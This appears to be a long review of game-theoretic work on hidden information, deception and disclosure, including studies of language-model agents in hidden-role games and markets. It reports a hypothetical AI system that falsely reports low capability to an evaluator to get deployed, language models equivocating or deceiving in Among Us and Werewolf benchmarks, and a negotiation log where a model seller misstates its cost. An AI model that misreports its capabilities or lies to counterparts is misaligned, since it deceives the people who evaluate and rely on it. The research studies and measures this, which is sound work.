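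The first test has two possible targets and an exact solution that was already known. For roughly the first half of the game, the informed vehicle moves the same way whichever target it has. It then heads for the real one, revealing it completely, but by then its opponent has less time to respond. Alice, the agent that learned to hide her goal on a grid, also turned late, but she did so because her training objective penalised revealing the goal, whereas the vehicle hides its target only because that improves its result.

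The new method relies on an earlier finding that the informed player never needs to randomise over more actions at any moment than there are possible types. With two targets and ten time steps, the game becomes a tree with 1,024 endpoints. The algorithm first picks how the vehicle's choices will split the opponent's belief at each branch. It then computes the best movements for those beliefs, which is again a standard linear-quadratic problem, adjusts the splits to reduce the vehicle's cost, and repeats. The algorithm took under a minute in the first test, compared with five minutes for an earlier method.

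Re-solving the rest of the game at each step took 72 milliseconds on average, so a drone could replan as it flies. In a simulated landing under attack, random disturbances changed the attacker's velocity. Replanning lowered the drone's average cost by about 0.11 over 1,600 runs, but the effect varied so widely that it probably made some runs worse. The approach also depends on there being few types. Three targets would give 59,049 endpoints instead of 1,024. Ghimire and colleagues leave faster methods for the uninformed side to future work, so a pursuer doesn't yet get the same help. (Hidden-role games, in which players conceal which side they are on, come up in the next section.)

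### When doubt helps both players

In the games so far, whatever the informed player gained, its opponent lost. Other games leave room for cooperation, but private information can prevent it. Sorin, reviewing the 1995 book that collected Aumann and Maschler's reports, notes that they found cases where cooperation would benefit both players but can't occur in equilibrium, because of incomplete information, lack of trust and the possibility of cheating. Doubt can also allow cooperation that would be impossible if the players were certain.

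If two players know each other's payoffs and how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma they will play, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they don't cooperate then either, and the argument carries back to the first round. Yet people in experiments often cooperate. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that incomplete information about a player's options, motivation or behaviour can explain this cooperation.

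Suppose Ann and Bob play a game with three rounds. In each round, they decide at the same time whether to help each other. Helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Ann thinks there is a 0.4 probability that Bob is a *reciprocator*, who plays tit-for-tat, helping in the first round and then copying what Ann did in the round before. Otherwise he is ordinary and cares only about his own payoff. Ann is ordinary, and Bob knows it.

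In the third round, Ann and an ordinary Bob both refuse to help. An ordinary Bob also refuses in the second round, since he can't get Ann to help in the third. Ann helps in the second round because she gives up 1, while the chance that Bob is a reciprocator who would return her help with 3 is worth 1.2 on average. In the first round, an ordinary Bob helps, because refusing would show Ann that he isn't a reciprocator. She would then refuse in the second round, so he would save 1 and lose 3. Ann also helps in the first round because a reciprocator would return her help. The table shows their total payoffs, with Ann's first.

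| Bob's type | Ann knows his type | Ann doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |
| Reciprocator | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |

An ordinary Bob takes advantage of Ann in the second round, and she loses 1. But she gained 2 in the first round, when he was still pretending to be a reciprocator, so she ends up better off than if she had known what he was. Here Bob's concealment helps both of them and leaves a genuine reciprocator no worse off.

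In longer games, an ordinary player can imitate a reciprocator early on and then defect as the end approaches. James Andreoni and John Miller tested this explanation with human players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They controlled whether players could build a reputation and varied players' beliefs about how likely their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. The players' responses strongly supported the prediction. Reputation can't fully explain cooperation, though, because many people also cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

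The result depends on what the doubt is about. If Ann thought Bob might be someone who always helps, whatever she does, she would have no reason to help him, and an ordinary Bob would gain nothing by imitating such a person. Pei (2021), in *Lecture 10*, points out that reputation models assume at least one type whose strategy is fixed in advance, while Aumann and Maschler's models have no such type. Anyone using a reputation model therefore has to justify that assumption. Doubt about a player's type isn't the only possible explanation for cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that it can also occur in equilibrium if the players are slightly unsure how many rounds there will be. But so can almost any other outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, including outcomes much worse than cooperation.

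Ann's doubt can also hurt a genuine reciprocator. Suppose her initial probability that Bob is a reciprocator is only 0.2. In one equilibrium, she refuses in the first round, and an ordinary Bob helps half the time. If she sees him help, that probability rises to 1/3, and she then helps one time in three. A genuine reciprocator's expected payoff over the three rounds is −1/3, compared with 3 if Ann had known his type, so he would prove his type if he could. Ann would then take a lack of proof to mean that Bob was ordinary, as the buyer did with the missing certificate, and she and an ordinary Bob would no longer help each other.

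## How are beliefs manipulated, and what can the target do?

The informed players in the previous section did well mostly by giving little away. An agent can also make its opponent believe something false. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) defines a deceptive policy as one that knowingly installs a false belief in another agent, and gives formal tests for it. The deceiver must expect to do at least as well with this policy as with any other. For some part of the interaction, the victim must think another type at least as likely as the deceiver's real one. By acting on its belief, the victim must also do worse than it would if it could see through the bluff.

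### Cases the definition leaves out

The test for false belief excludes some harmful cases. When a third of the patient cars in the merging example flash along with the hurried ones, the highway car yields to every flashing car and gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3 from each patient car that flashes. But it assigns a probability of only 0.25 to a flashing car being hurried, so a patient car's flash doesn't count as deception.

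The victim also can't observe its loss, because it never learns what a wiser version of itself would have earned. Alon and colleagues therefore estimate the loss as the difference between the reward the victim gets and the reward it expected. In the merging example that difference is zero, because yielding gives a reward of 1 whichever type of car gets the gap.

Failed attempts don't count either, although they can be costly. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, don't define deception, but their framework can represent an attempt that fails because the sender is wrong about what its target knows. It builds on *influence diagrams*, which have a node for each chance event, decision and payoff, and arrows for what depends on what and what each agent sees before it decides. (Ward and others used a causal version of these diagrams in 2023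 to define deception by AI systems.)

Theorists usually assume that all agents agree on the diagram. Foxabbott and colleagues give each agent its own diagram, along with beliefs about the others' diagrams, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. They also drop Harsanyi's assumption that all these beliefs come from the same prior probabilities.

In their example, a person tests an AI system before deciding whether to deploy it. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and otherwise low, and the system reports it as high or low. The person can see the true capability and only wants to know whether the report is honest. The system wrongly believes that the person is screening for dangerous capabilities and can see only the report. A highly capable system therefore reports "low" and expects the person to deploy it. The person sees that the report is false and decides not to deploy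 the system.

The system gets −1 and the person gets 0, whereas an honest report would have given each of them 1. Both would have done better if the system had known what the test was for. A real evaluator might still keep the purpose secret to find out whether the system lies when it thinks it won't be caught.

Foxabbott and colleagues argue that ordinary equilibrium analysis handles this case badly. The person knows that the game the system believes they are playing isn't the real one, so the person's expected payoff doesn't depend on what they would do in it. An equilibrium can therefore have the person acting at random in that game, even though the system believes that the person is rational and takes the game seriously.

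Their alternative is to cut off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth, find the best response at the bottom and work upwards. Suppose the system thinks the person expects honest reports. It predicts that the person will deploy it whenever it reports "low", so it always reports "low". The person, who knows how the system sees the test, predicts this and deploys the system only when the report is true.

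### Misleading a cautious player with the truth

An agent can lose by acting on accurate information. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, give an example in which player A goes left or right and player B then chooses between two outcomes. A gets 0 or 2 if it goes left, and 1 or 3 if it goes right. A cannot reliably predict B's choice, so it compares the worst outcome on each side and goes right, which guarantees it at least 1. B then picks the outcome it prefers, which gives A 3 and B 2.

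Now suppose B commits in advance to choosing the outcome worth 2 to A if A goes left. A then goes left, because that guarantees it a payoff of 2. The commitment raises A's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers its actual payoff from 3 to 2. B gets 3 instead of 2.

B would have chosen that outcome on the left anyway, so A has learned something true. A makes the worse choice because B didn't reveal what it would do on the right. If B had also revealed that it would choose the outcome worth 3 to A there, A would have gone right. Like the judge in the prosecutor example, A ends up with no false belief, so the definition of deception above doesn't apply.

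Being sceptical of B's silence doesn't protect A. A buyer who assumes the worst about a seller with no certificate avoids overpaying. But when A assumes the worst about the side B says nothing about, this leads A to the side B prefers.

Whether this manipulation works depends on the payoffs. If A's two payoffs on the left are swapped, B's preferred outcome there gives A 0, so B's announcing that outcome gives A no reason to go left.

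#### How few disclosures B needs

Artemov and Prud'homme extend this to games in which A and B take turns and each chooses between two options *n* times, so the game tree has depth 2*n* and 4ⁿ possible endings. They call an ending *inducible* if there is a path to it that A would follow once it knew B's moves along the way. This requires that, at each of A's moves, staying on the path gives A a strictly higher guaranteed payoff than leaving it.

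Their theorem states that B can bring about any inducible ending with at most *n* truthful disclosures, one for each of its own moves on the path. If each player moves ten times, there are over a million endings, but B never needs more than ten disclosures.

The proof is short because the definition of an inducible ending already contains most of the argument. The theorem doesn't give the number of inducible endings. In one example with two moves each, the 16 endings are worth 0 to 15 to A, in order from left to right, and only those worth 10, 11, 14 and 15 are inducible. A could guarantee itself 10 without any disclosure, so B can't make A worse off than that. B also has to find the inducible ending it likes best, and the number of paths to consider grows exponentially with the length of the game.

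The theorem relies on worst-case reasoning, since A compares only guaranteed payoffs. Artemov and Prud'homme expect the mechanism to work with other decision rules too, but leave this to future work. In the small example, it works for some players who maximise their expected payoff. Suppose A thinks that B will choose the outcome worth 3 on the right with probability *q*. Going right is worth 1 + 2*q* to A. After B's commitment, going left is worth 2, so A goes left if *q* is below 1/2. If A knows B's payoffs, it can work out that *q* is 1, so it still goes right after B's commitment.

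### Exploiting a simpler reasoner

B took advantage of how A chooses. An agent can also take advantage of how another agent learns, if it can predict what the other will conclude from each action. This is why exaggerated motion worked on a naive learner.

Alon and colleagues rank agents by their *depth of mentalising*. A level −1 agent doesn't model other agents, a level 0 agent models others as level −1, and a level 1 agent models others as level 0, including what they will infer from its actions. In a hierarchy like this, an agent has no correct model of an opponent above its own level, so it interprets that opponent's behaviour as that of a simpler agent.

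They simulated this in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of 1 unit. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The level 0 receiver thinks it may be facing a sender that makes random offers or a self-interested one that wants to keep as much as it can. Self-interested senders raise their offers after a rejection, up to a limit, so the receiver holds out for more. Rejection has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver accepts whatever it offers.

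A level 1 sender manipulates the receiver by opening with a fairly high offer. A simple self-interested sender would hardly ever make such an offer, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, the receiver still believes the offers are random and keeps accepting. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much it insisted on keeping.

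#### Deceiving the deceiver

Alon and colleagues also simulated the third of Aumann and Maschler's games, in which the informed player can guarantee itself an average of 1. Against a level 0 opponent, it can do much better. When the true state is A, it plays the row that a simple player would choose in state B. The opponent concludes that the state is B and chooses the first column. That column would give the informed player 0 in state B, but it gives 4 in state A. (The paper's text swaps the first two columns, but its payoffs fit only this version.)

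A level 2 opponent expects the bluff and chooses the third column, so the bluffer loses 2. The bluffer has no model of an opponent that could detect the bluff, so it attributes the surprising choice to chance and keeps losing. An extra level of reasoning therefore helps an agent only if its opponent hasn't added one too. Blackwell's tallying strategy needs no model of the opponent, and it protects the uninformed player in this kind of game in the long run.

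### Noticing behaviour that doesn't fit

Alon and colleagues propose a defence that only requires the victim to notice that the deceiver's behaviour doesn't fit any opponent the victim can imagine, even if the victim doesn't understand the deceiver.

For each type it can imagine, the receiver in the ultimatum game simulates many sequences of offers and rewards, then checks whether the real offers look typical of that type. One way to do this is to compress the real offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compare how much they shrink with how much the simulated offers do, since repetitive offers compress more than varied ones. The receiver also checks whether its total reward so far is within the range the simulations predict. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.

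Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a fixed defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every later offer, so neither agent gets anything more. This threat matters because the deceiver knows how the checks work and can predict when they will raise an alarm.

The level 1 sender still pretended to be random when it faced this receiver, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total reward within the expected range. With one combination of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Under most settings, the sender that insisted on keeping the larger share didn't engage, because the offers it would have had to make weren't worthwhile for it.

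The defence also worked for the bluffer in the other game. The bluffer noticed that a level 0 opponent wouldn't choose the third column, and switched to the row with the best worst-case payoff, which in this game is also the honest row. The level 2 opponent's best response was then the column that gives both players 0, so the bluffer no longer lost 2 each time.

#### The cost of false alarms

A more equal split can still leave the receiver with less. A random sender offers half the money on average, so a receiver that accepts everything earns about 6 over 12 rounds. A receiver that raises a false alarm after the third round would end up with about 1.5.

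Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two checks. The strictest combinations flagged senders that really were random, and the receiver lost most of the benefit of playing. Against the level 1 sender that was content with the smaller share, some combinations hardly changed the receiver's reward compared with having no alarm, but others cut it by more than half. No combination was best against every sender.

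An alarm can also go off because a partner makes random mistakes, or because the receiver started with a wrong estimate of how common each type is. A partner that is more generous than expected also triggers the reward check, unless the designer makes the check one-sided. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a graded measure of how well the behaviour fits the receiver's expectations, which would allow a milder response.

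Sometimes the victim of a deception should act the same way even after noticing it. Suppose the highway car expects only the hurried cars, 10 in every 100, to flash, but sees 40 flash. Its reward check would find nothing wrong, but counting the flashes would show that some patient cars were posing as hurried. The highway car still couldn't tell which ones, and it should keep yielding unless more than 60 cars in 100 flashed, because up to that point at least one flashing car in six would be hurried. If it switched to holding, its average payoff from meeting a flashing car would fall from 1 to 0, and each hurried car would get −9 instead of 2.

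### Hiding a role

In hidden-role games, such as Werewolf and Among Us, players have to work out who is on which side. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) used such a game to test whether agents benefit from being rewarded for misleading others.

In their game, four blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes more than one of them. A red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a green one cuts wood. Only the red soldier can see which team the others are on. The soldiers can't talk, so the blue ones have to judge the others by how they move and whom they shoot.

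Aitchison and colleagues gave red a bonus based on what an observer would infer from each action, an approach they call *Bayesian belief manipulation*. Red estimates

ρ = π_red(*a*) / Σ_z π_z(*a*) *P*(*z*)

where π_z(*a*) is the probability that a soldier with role *z* would take action *a* in red's situation, and *P*(*z*) is the probability that the observer currently gives to that role. By Bayes' rule, ρ is the factor by which the action multiplies the observer's belief that the soldier is red. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when that belief falls and negative when it rises.

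Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the soldier it is watching is red. If red soldiers take an action 60% of the time and others take it 10% of the time, the average is 20%, so ρ is 3. Blue's belief rises to 0.6, and red's bonus is about −1.1. If red soldiers take the action 10% of the time and others take it 35% of the time, ρ is 1/3. Blue's belief falls to about 0.07, and red's bonus is about 1.1.

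Red has to estimate all this from blue's point of view, including what blue thinks red can see. Shooting towards the general gives red away if blue knows that red has spotted the general, but reveals much less if blue thinks red hasn't. Red's bonus also grows as its real role seems less likely, whereas the penalty that taught Alice to hide her goal on the grid gave her nothing extra for pointing an observer to the wrong goal.

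#### Wrong beliefs with little gain

Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus, which made up roughly a quarter of red's reward, and four without it. By the end of training, blue soldiers gave other soldiers' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. The researchers calculate that a blue soldier who knew only its own role and the size of each team would score 0.659, so they conclude that deceptive red soldiers left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. That conclusion is uncertain because each group had only four training runs. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, and both include 0.659.

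Red gained little from blue's confusion. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, and the improvement appeared only at the end of training. Red loses 10 points if blue gets the general and gains 10 for killing him. Blue learned more slowly against deceptive opponents but eventually did just as well. Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive, either because deception wasn't worth much in this game or because useful deception was hard to learn.

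The green soldier, which had no bonus in either group, became increasingly deceptive. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pose as green, so blue became hostile to soldiers that looked green, and the real green soldier had to hide its identity to survive.

### Measuring beliefs instead of wins

Aitchison and colleagues could separate red's effect on beliefs from its effect on the score because their agents reported how likely they thought each role was. Tests of language models have often relied on who wins. *Among Us* (2025) had language models play the game, in which impostors try to avoid detection while crewmates complete tasks, and players meet to discuss whom they suspect. It used Elo scores, the chess rating system, to rate models' ability to deceive and to detect deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews such studies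 and reports that reasoning models are often good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception.

An impostor can win without deceiving anyone, though, for instance if the crewmates suspect it but fail to agree on a vote. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, presents AmongUs-X, a benchmark designed to separate deception from winning. It covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. The benchmark prompts agents for their beliefs at fixed points during each meeting and uses their answers to calculate eight measures of detection, deception, influence and grounding.

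Ratings based on win rates tracked how well crewmates detected impostors, but did not track how well impostors deceived at all. An impostor's rating is therefore poor evidence of how good the model is at deceiving. Mirakhor also found that the agents' stated beliefs were well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave roughly matched how often they were right. The method depends on this, since answers unrelated to the evidence would be of little use. However, calibration doesn't show that an agent votes according to the belief it states.

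Asking for beliefs can also detect manipulation that involves no false statement. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), Milkowski and Weninger found that language models deceive mostly by equivocating rather than by telling outright lies. Checking whether each statement is true would miss much of this, just as it would miss B's selective commitment.

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) applies the same idea to single messages in Werewolf. It measures what observing agents believe about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation. An accusation may make its target look guilty while making the accuser look suspicious, and neither the game's final result nor a label of "honest" or "deceptive" would show both effects.

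## Can more information leave the agents worse off?

An agent deciding alone can't lose from free information, because it can ignore what it learns. This point comes from David Blackwell, according to *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a study of markets whose traders are language models. The point no longer holds when other agents change their behaviour because of what the first agent knows.

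Suppose a used machine is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to a buyer, and the seller values it at 80% of that. If neither knows its value, the machine is worth 40 on average to the seller and 50 to the buyer, so both gain from a sale at 45. Now suppose the seller inspects the machine and the buyer knows this. The seller won't accept less than 80 for a good machine, but the buyer won't pay that much because the seller would also accept it for a worthless one. Good machines therefore don't sell, as with Akerlof's used cars, and the seller's expected payoff falls from 45 to 40.

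The inspection hurts the seller because the buyer responds to it. If the buyer had never heard of the inspection, the seller would have sold worthless machines for 45 and kept good ones, for an average of 62.5. The seller would like to promise to ignore the inspection, but the buyer has no reason to believe that promise.

### News that prevents insurance

Information can also hurt everyone when everyone gets it at once. Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of corn and the other none, with equal chances. Each farmer values corn at the square root of the number of sacks, so 100 sacks are worth 10 and 50 are worth about 7.07. If they agree beforehand to split the harvest equally, each is certain to get 50 sacks. If a forecaster announces who will get the harvest before they can agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected value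 is therefore 5 instead of 7.07.

The forecast was free and accurate, and both farmers heard it. Yet each would have given up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to prevent it, since 25 sacks for certain are also worth 5. Hirshleifer (1971) argued more generally in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that risk-averse people who haven't yet traded would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet. The same announcement does no harm if it comes after the farmers have made a binding agreement to share.

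Hirshleifer adds that the conclusion may change if people can use the news to produce more. In the farmers' case, the news would have to double the lucky farmer's harvest to 200 sacks just to make up for the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* models a similar trade-off, in which public information lets people respond better to shocks on their own but restricts the trades they would have used to share the risk.

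### Profiting from early news

Hirshleifer's main example shows how information can be valuable to one person and worthless to the community. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if it is wet (probability 0.6) or 80 if it is dry. They can trade claims to next year's corn that are valid only if the year is wet or only if it is dry. A wet-year claim to one unit trades for 0.3 units of current corn, and a dry-year claim trades for 0.5.

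Suppose one person learns that next year will be wet. That person can sell claims to 80 units of dry-year corn for 40, use the money to buy 133 wet-year claims, and have 333 units next year instead of 200. If everyone learns this, the price of dry-year claims falls to zero, and each person ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. The insider's profit comes entirely from other people, so any effort spent getting the news early is a waste for the community.

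The insider may still have a reason to reveal the news. If it first puts all its wealth of 200 into wet-year claims and then publishes the news, the price of those claims rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and its wealth rises to 333. It could also try to sell the information, but Hirshleifer points out that anyone could claim to have it.

Private news can also leave production unchanged when it ought to change. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow either 25 extra units for a wet year or 24 for a dry one. At current prices, these are worth 7.5 and 12. Even someone who knows the year will be wet gains more by investing in the dry-year crop, because others will pay 12 for a claim to it. If the news is public, everyone invests in the wet-year crop, and the community has more to eat.

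### Too much weight on a public report

A public report can do harm even when it doesn't prevent any trades. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study agents who want to match both the truth and one another. Imagine many forecasting agents, each publishing an estimate of next year's electricity demand. Agent *i* has a loss of

(1 − *r*)(*aᵢ* − θ)² + *r*(*Lᵢ* − *L̄*)

where *aᵢ* is its estimate and θ is the true demand. *Lᵢ* is the average squared distance between its estimate and everyone else's, and *L̄* is the average of *Lᵢ* over all agents. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much agents care about matching. Since only relative distance counts, what one agent gains by matching, others lose. The agents' average payoff therefore depends only on how accurate their estimates are.

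Everyone sees a public report *y*, and each agent also has a private estimate *xᵢ*. Both are correct on average but contain random errors. Their *precisions*, α for the report and β for the private estimates, are one divided by the variance of the error. In the only equilibrium, each agent publishes

*aᵢ* = [α*y* + (1 − *r*)β*xᵢ*] / [α + (1 − *r*)β]

An agent that cared only about accuracy would use the same formula without the factor 1 − *r*. Agents that want to match one another give the report extra weight because everyone has seen it, so it helps them predict what the others will publish. This is rational for each of them, but it makes their estimates less accurate.

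The table shows the effect when *r* is 3/4 and the private estimates have a precision of 1.

| Precision of the report | Weight agents give it | Most accurate weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

A poor report increases the average error by a third. The error falls again as the report becomes more precise, but having the report is no better than having none until its precision reaches 1/2.

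#### How often does this happen?

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment that shares the original paper's main title, argues that the model actually supports transparency. A slightly more precise report does harm only if

α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

The right-hand side is positive only when *r* is above 1/2, so improving the report can do harm only if agents care more about matching one another than about the truth. The right-hand side is highest at *r* = 3/4, where it equals 1/8, so the variance of the report's error must also be more than eight times that of each agent's own estimate. Svensson thinks this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on analysing the economy than any private agent does.

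The case for publishing a report is less one-sided. Svensson also shows that publishing a report is better than publishing none only if α/β is above 2*r* − 1. If *r* is 0.9, the report has to be at least 80% as precise as each agent's own estimate. Svensson replies that an equally precise report always meets this condition, and that some public information always exists. This argument is convincing for central banks, but less so for agents who have good information of their own and receive a rough estimate from a central source.

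Replying under the same title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong called Svensson's comment an important contribution that opened the debate on how much the effect matters in practice. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the original conclusion becomes considerably stronger if the central bank also acts on the economy directly. Other changes to the model weaken it. Svensson cites work in which more public information is beneficial because of increasing returns to scale or the way firms compete. Matching each other's actions has no value to the group as a whole in the model, but it does for two drivers choosing sides of a road, who need an announcement they can both hear.

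An informed agent may also stay silent because it fears others will overreact. Murayama (2025) studies networks in which an agent can commit to sharing its information publicly. In a network with a core and a periphery, a peripheral agent may withhold its information to stop the core agents from responding too strongly. This can happen even when sharing would benefit the group, and the losses can be large.

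Sometimes information helps the agents but harms outsiders. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel, 2026) models platforms that collect data from competing firms and sell them recommendations. One of its examples is RealPage, whose rental-pricing software is the subject of a US antitrust case. When firms compete on price, customers do best if the platform reveals nothing to firms about the state of the market or their rivals. Even the design that maximises the firms' profits reveals only part of this information if the firms' private circumstances vary enough.

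### Ten language models in three markets

Theorists usually choose a disclosure rule by working out how rational receivers would respond, as in the prosecutor example. Erdogan and colleagues instead tried several rules on ten language models and measured the results. In the main experiments, separate copies of one model played all the roles, each instructed to maximise its own gain. The prompts gave true information at one of three levels.

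| Market | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in two resources | Own values | Which resource the other agent prefers | The other agent's exact values |
| Bargaining over one item | Own value or cost | Also that a profitable price exists | The buyer's value and the seller's cost |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | Own value or cost | Also the order of buyers by value and sellers by cost | Everyone's exact value or cost |

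Information can help agents find a good deal, and it can also help one of them claim a larger share. In an example with values taken from the study, agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and three of Y. A values X at 45 a unit and Y at 55, while B values X at 95 and Y at 5. If they exchange all three of A's units of X for all three of B's units of Y, A gains 30 and B gains 270. Their combined gain of 300 is the most they can achieve. If A gives only one unit of X for the three units of Y, A's gain rises to 120, but B's falls to 80 and the combined gain falls to 200.

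If A knows only that B prefers X, demanding this second trade is risky. B might value X at 55 and Y at 45, in which case it would lose 80 by accepting and would refuse. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain. Knowing which item B prefers is enough for them to find the best trade, and from the exact values A mainly learns how much more it can demand.

#### Measuring what the agents found and what they agreed

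Erdogan and colleagues used three measures to separate these effects. *Realised performance*, *W*, is the score of the final outcome. In trade and auctions, this is the total gain as a share of the maximum. *Candidate quality*, *Q*, is the score of the best offer either agent made that would leave neither worse off than not trading. The *realisation gap* is *Q* − *W*. If A and B discuss the full exchange but settle on one unit of X for three of Y, *Q* is 1, *W* is 2/3 and the gap is 1/3.

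In bargaining, every sale of a given item creates the same total gain, so the score measures how evenly the agents split it. For a price *p*, a seller's cost *c* and a buyer's value *v*, the score is

*W* = 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)²

The score is 1 for an equal split and 0 if there is no deal. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80, a price of 60 scores 1 and a price of 75 scores 0.44.

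In auctions, *Q* measures the gains available if every profitable buyer-seller pair traded. The submitted prices determine the pairs, but a pair counts even if the buyer's bid is too low for the sale to go through.

#### Trade

Erdogan and colleagues had each model play 90 two-resource markets at each level of disclosure, with up to eight messages per negotiation. When they replaced coarse disclosure with full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 97.2% to 88.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse. But GPT-6 Luna's gains rose from 68.9% to 79.0%, Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and Grok 4.3 also improved.

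This happened partly because several models became more demanding. Erdogan and colleagues counted *extractive* counteroffers, which increase the proposer's gain but reduce the total. In markets where B had more to gain from such demands, the average number per negotiation between copies of GPT-6 Sol rose from 0.63 to 1.50. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5% of it.

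Demanding more didn't always reduce total gains. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers with full disclosure, but its total rose. With Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both agents gained in every group of markets. These models may have benefited because they had more gains left to find. With only the ranking, Luna and Sonnet 5 reached about 70% of the maximum, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already close to 100%.

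#### Bargaining

In the bargaining experiment, with a limit of six messages, full disclosure raised the average score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for the other three. GPT-5.1 fell from 0.77 to 0.57, Grok 4.7 fell from 0.71 to 0.17, and GPT-5 mini also did worse. Among the models that improved, GPT-6 Sol rose from 0.71 to 0.83. The experiment used 15 pairs of costs and values, all of which allowed a profitable sale, and the buyer and seller each started half of the negotiations.

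Grok 4.7's result with full disclosure is bad only if an even split matters. Its agents reached a deal 80% of the time with coarse disclosure and every time with full disclosure, so with full disclosure they captured all the available gains. But the average score of their deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Candidate quality rose from 0.79 to 0.97, so someone had usually proposed a fair price, but the agents settled on a much less even one.

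The starting agent had a large advantage in short negotiations. With two messages, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or reject it. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. With coarse disclosure, the shares were 68.8% and 27.4%. An agent that knows the other's limit can set a price just inside that limit, so the other still gains slightly by accepting. The responder has little use for exact information, because it only needs to compare the price with its own value or cost.

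Longer negotiations reduced this advantage for most models. Under full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol's deals scored an average of 0.06 with a limit of two messages and 0.83 with a limit of six. Claude Opus 5.5's average was 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 was an exception, as its sellers still took 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when they didn't.

Too little information also hurt the agents. In one negotiation, a Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6, but neither knew the other's figure. The buyer offered 25. The seller wrote in its private notes that this would bring a profit of 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer then estimated in its notes that the seller's cost was above 25. It made a final offer of 26, which the seller rejected, and both got nothing. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this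 case doesn't prove that the seller meant to deceive or that its claim changed what the buyer did. Still, the claim could hardly have misled a buyer who knew the seller's cost.

Exact information seems especially useful when the gain from trade is small. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another, and in small-gain markets full disclosure raised the bargaining score for all six pairings, by 7.7 to 77.7 percentage points.

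#### Auctions

In the auction, all buyers and sellers submit one price each at the same time. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Full disclosure lowered total gains for nine of the ten models and raised them only for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Model | Share of maximum gains, coarse | Share of maximum gains, full |
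|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Candidate quality stayed above 99%, so the auction was still pairing the right buyers and sellers. They failed to trade because sellers asked for too much and buyers offered too little. Full disclosure led seller agents running on every model to ask for prices further above their costs, and buyer agents on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash to bid further below their values.

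This is partly a coordination problem. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40, and both know this. If both name the same price between 40 and 80, neither can gain by changing its price alone. But the buyer prefers a low price and the seller a high one, and they can't talk first. If the buyer bids 45 and the seller asks for 75, they miss a trade worth 40. An agent that doesn't know the other's limit has more reason to name a price close to its own limit.

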